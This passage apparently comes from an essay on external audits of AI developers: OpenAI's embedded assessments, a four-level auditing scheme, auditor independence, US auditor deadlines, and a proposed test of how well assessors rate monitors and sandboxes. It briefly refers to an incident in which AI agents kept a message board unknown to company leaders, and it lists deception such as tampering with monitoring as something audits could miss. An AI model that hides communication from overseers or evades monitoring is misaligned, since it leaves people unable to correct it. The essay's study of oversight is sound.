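In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved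 list. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

The missing messages matter because the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not hear about the agents' message board. An assessor who could read internal discussions might have learned of it, while one who could only test models or speak to approved staff would have had to rely on someone mentioning it.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported this in September as one of seven principles. A time-limited delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit.

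All four assessments are about how well OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models. That is part of adequacy, but nobody has asked the assessors whether OpenAI's capability thresholds are in the right place or how much risk the company should accept. This fits OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. An assessor who tests only the company's claims may never examine dangers those claims don't cover.

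### How much an auditor could find

An auditor's conclusion is less reliable when the auditor has had limited access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a brief check from a thorough one.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; remote access to models, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
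| 2 | Months; internal records, interviews, some continuous monitoring | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the areas sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

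Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced AI and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 at best. OpenAI's new assessments seem to fall between levels 1 and 2, since the assessors work on site with internal records but can examine only selected topics.

The proposal covers both compliance and adequacy. Auditors would check a company's practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. A higher level makes the auditor's conclusion more reliable but does not make the standard stricter, so an auditor could be almost certain that a company was following a weak framework. In one of the sample conclusions for level 2, the auditor confirms that the company followed its release procedure but does not say whether the procedure was good.

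If the company pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. For level 2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have other sources of income, disclose the terms of their work, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. From level 3 up, someone other than the company would have to pay them. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

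The US government has meanwhile pushed companies to hire outside auditors. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

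Companies may choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards. If the standards name particular controls, such as a person with the power to stop a dangerous test, auditors could report that a company's framework lacks one, which would be a limited judgement of adequacy. If the standards say only that controls must be "appropriate", auditors will probably judge the company against its own rules. The companies will hire the auditors and presumably pay them. Outsiders will learn little unless the auditors can publish their findings.

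OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but worries that OpenAI is replacing Altman's stronger promise with a weaker one. Four studies of alignment and monitoring also probably don't amount to an audit of internal controls, which would have to examine who can restart a paused test and whether warnings reach the right people.

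### Testing the judges

The best way to test whether outsiders can judge adequacy is to see whether their ratings predict later incidents. Researchers could compare the twelve companies' scores with the number of incidents each company has over the following two years. They would have to adjust for how much work each company's agents do and how well the company monitors for problems, since one with good monitoring will find more near misses than one that is not checking. Even then, with only twelve companies, the correlation between scores and incidents would need to be at least about 0.6 in magnitude to be unlikely to arise by chance.

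Rating safeguards would be more informative than rating companies, because there are many more safeguards to rate. Suppose that outside assessors examine 100 monitors, sandboxes and access controls at several companies and mark 40 of them as weak. A separate team, which has not seen the ratings, then tries to break all 100. If it breaks 24 of the 40 weak ones (60%) and only 6 of the other 60 (10%), the assessors can tell a good safeguard from a bad one. If it breaks about the same share of both groups, the ratings are of little use, and the money would be better spent on checking compliance.

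The attacks should follow within days, because it would be wrong for assessors to withhold a serious weakness from a company for a year. Two groups of assessors should also rate the safeguards separately before comparing results, which would provide the measure of agreement that the grading studies need.

This experiment would not show whether a company has set its threshold for biological weapons correctly, or whether its remaining risk of causing a catastrophe is acceptable. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and nobody can stage one as a test. An outsider can still examine the company's argument on these questions and say where it fails, as METR did with Anthropic's in May, but nobody can yet check how often such criticism is right.
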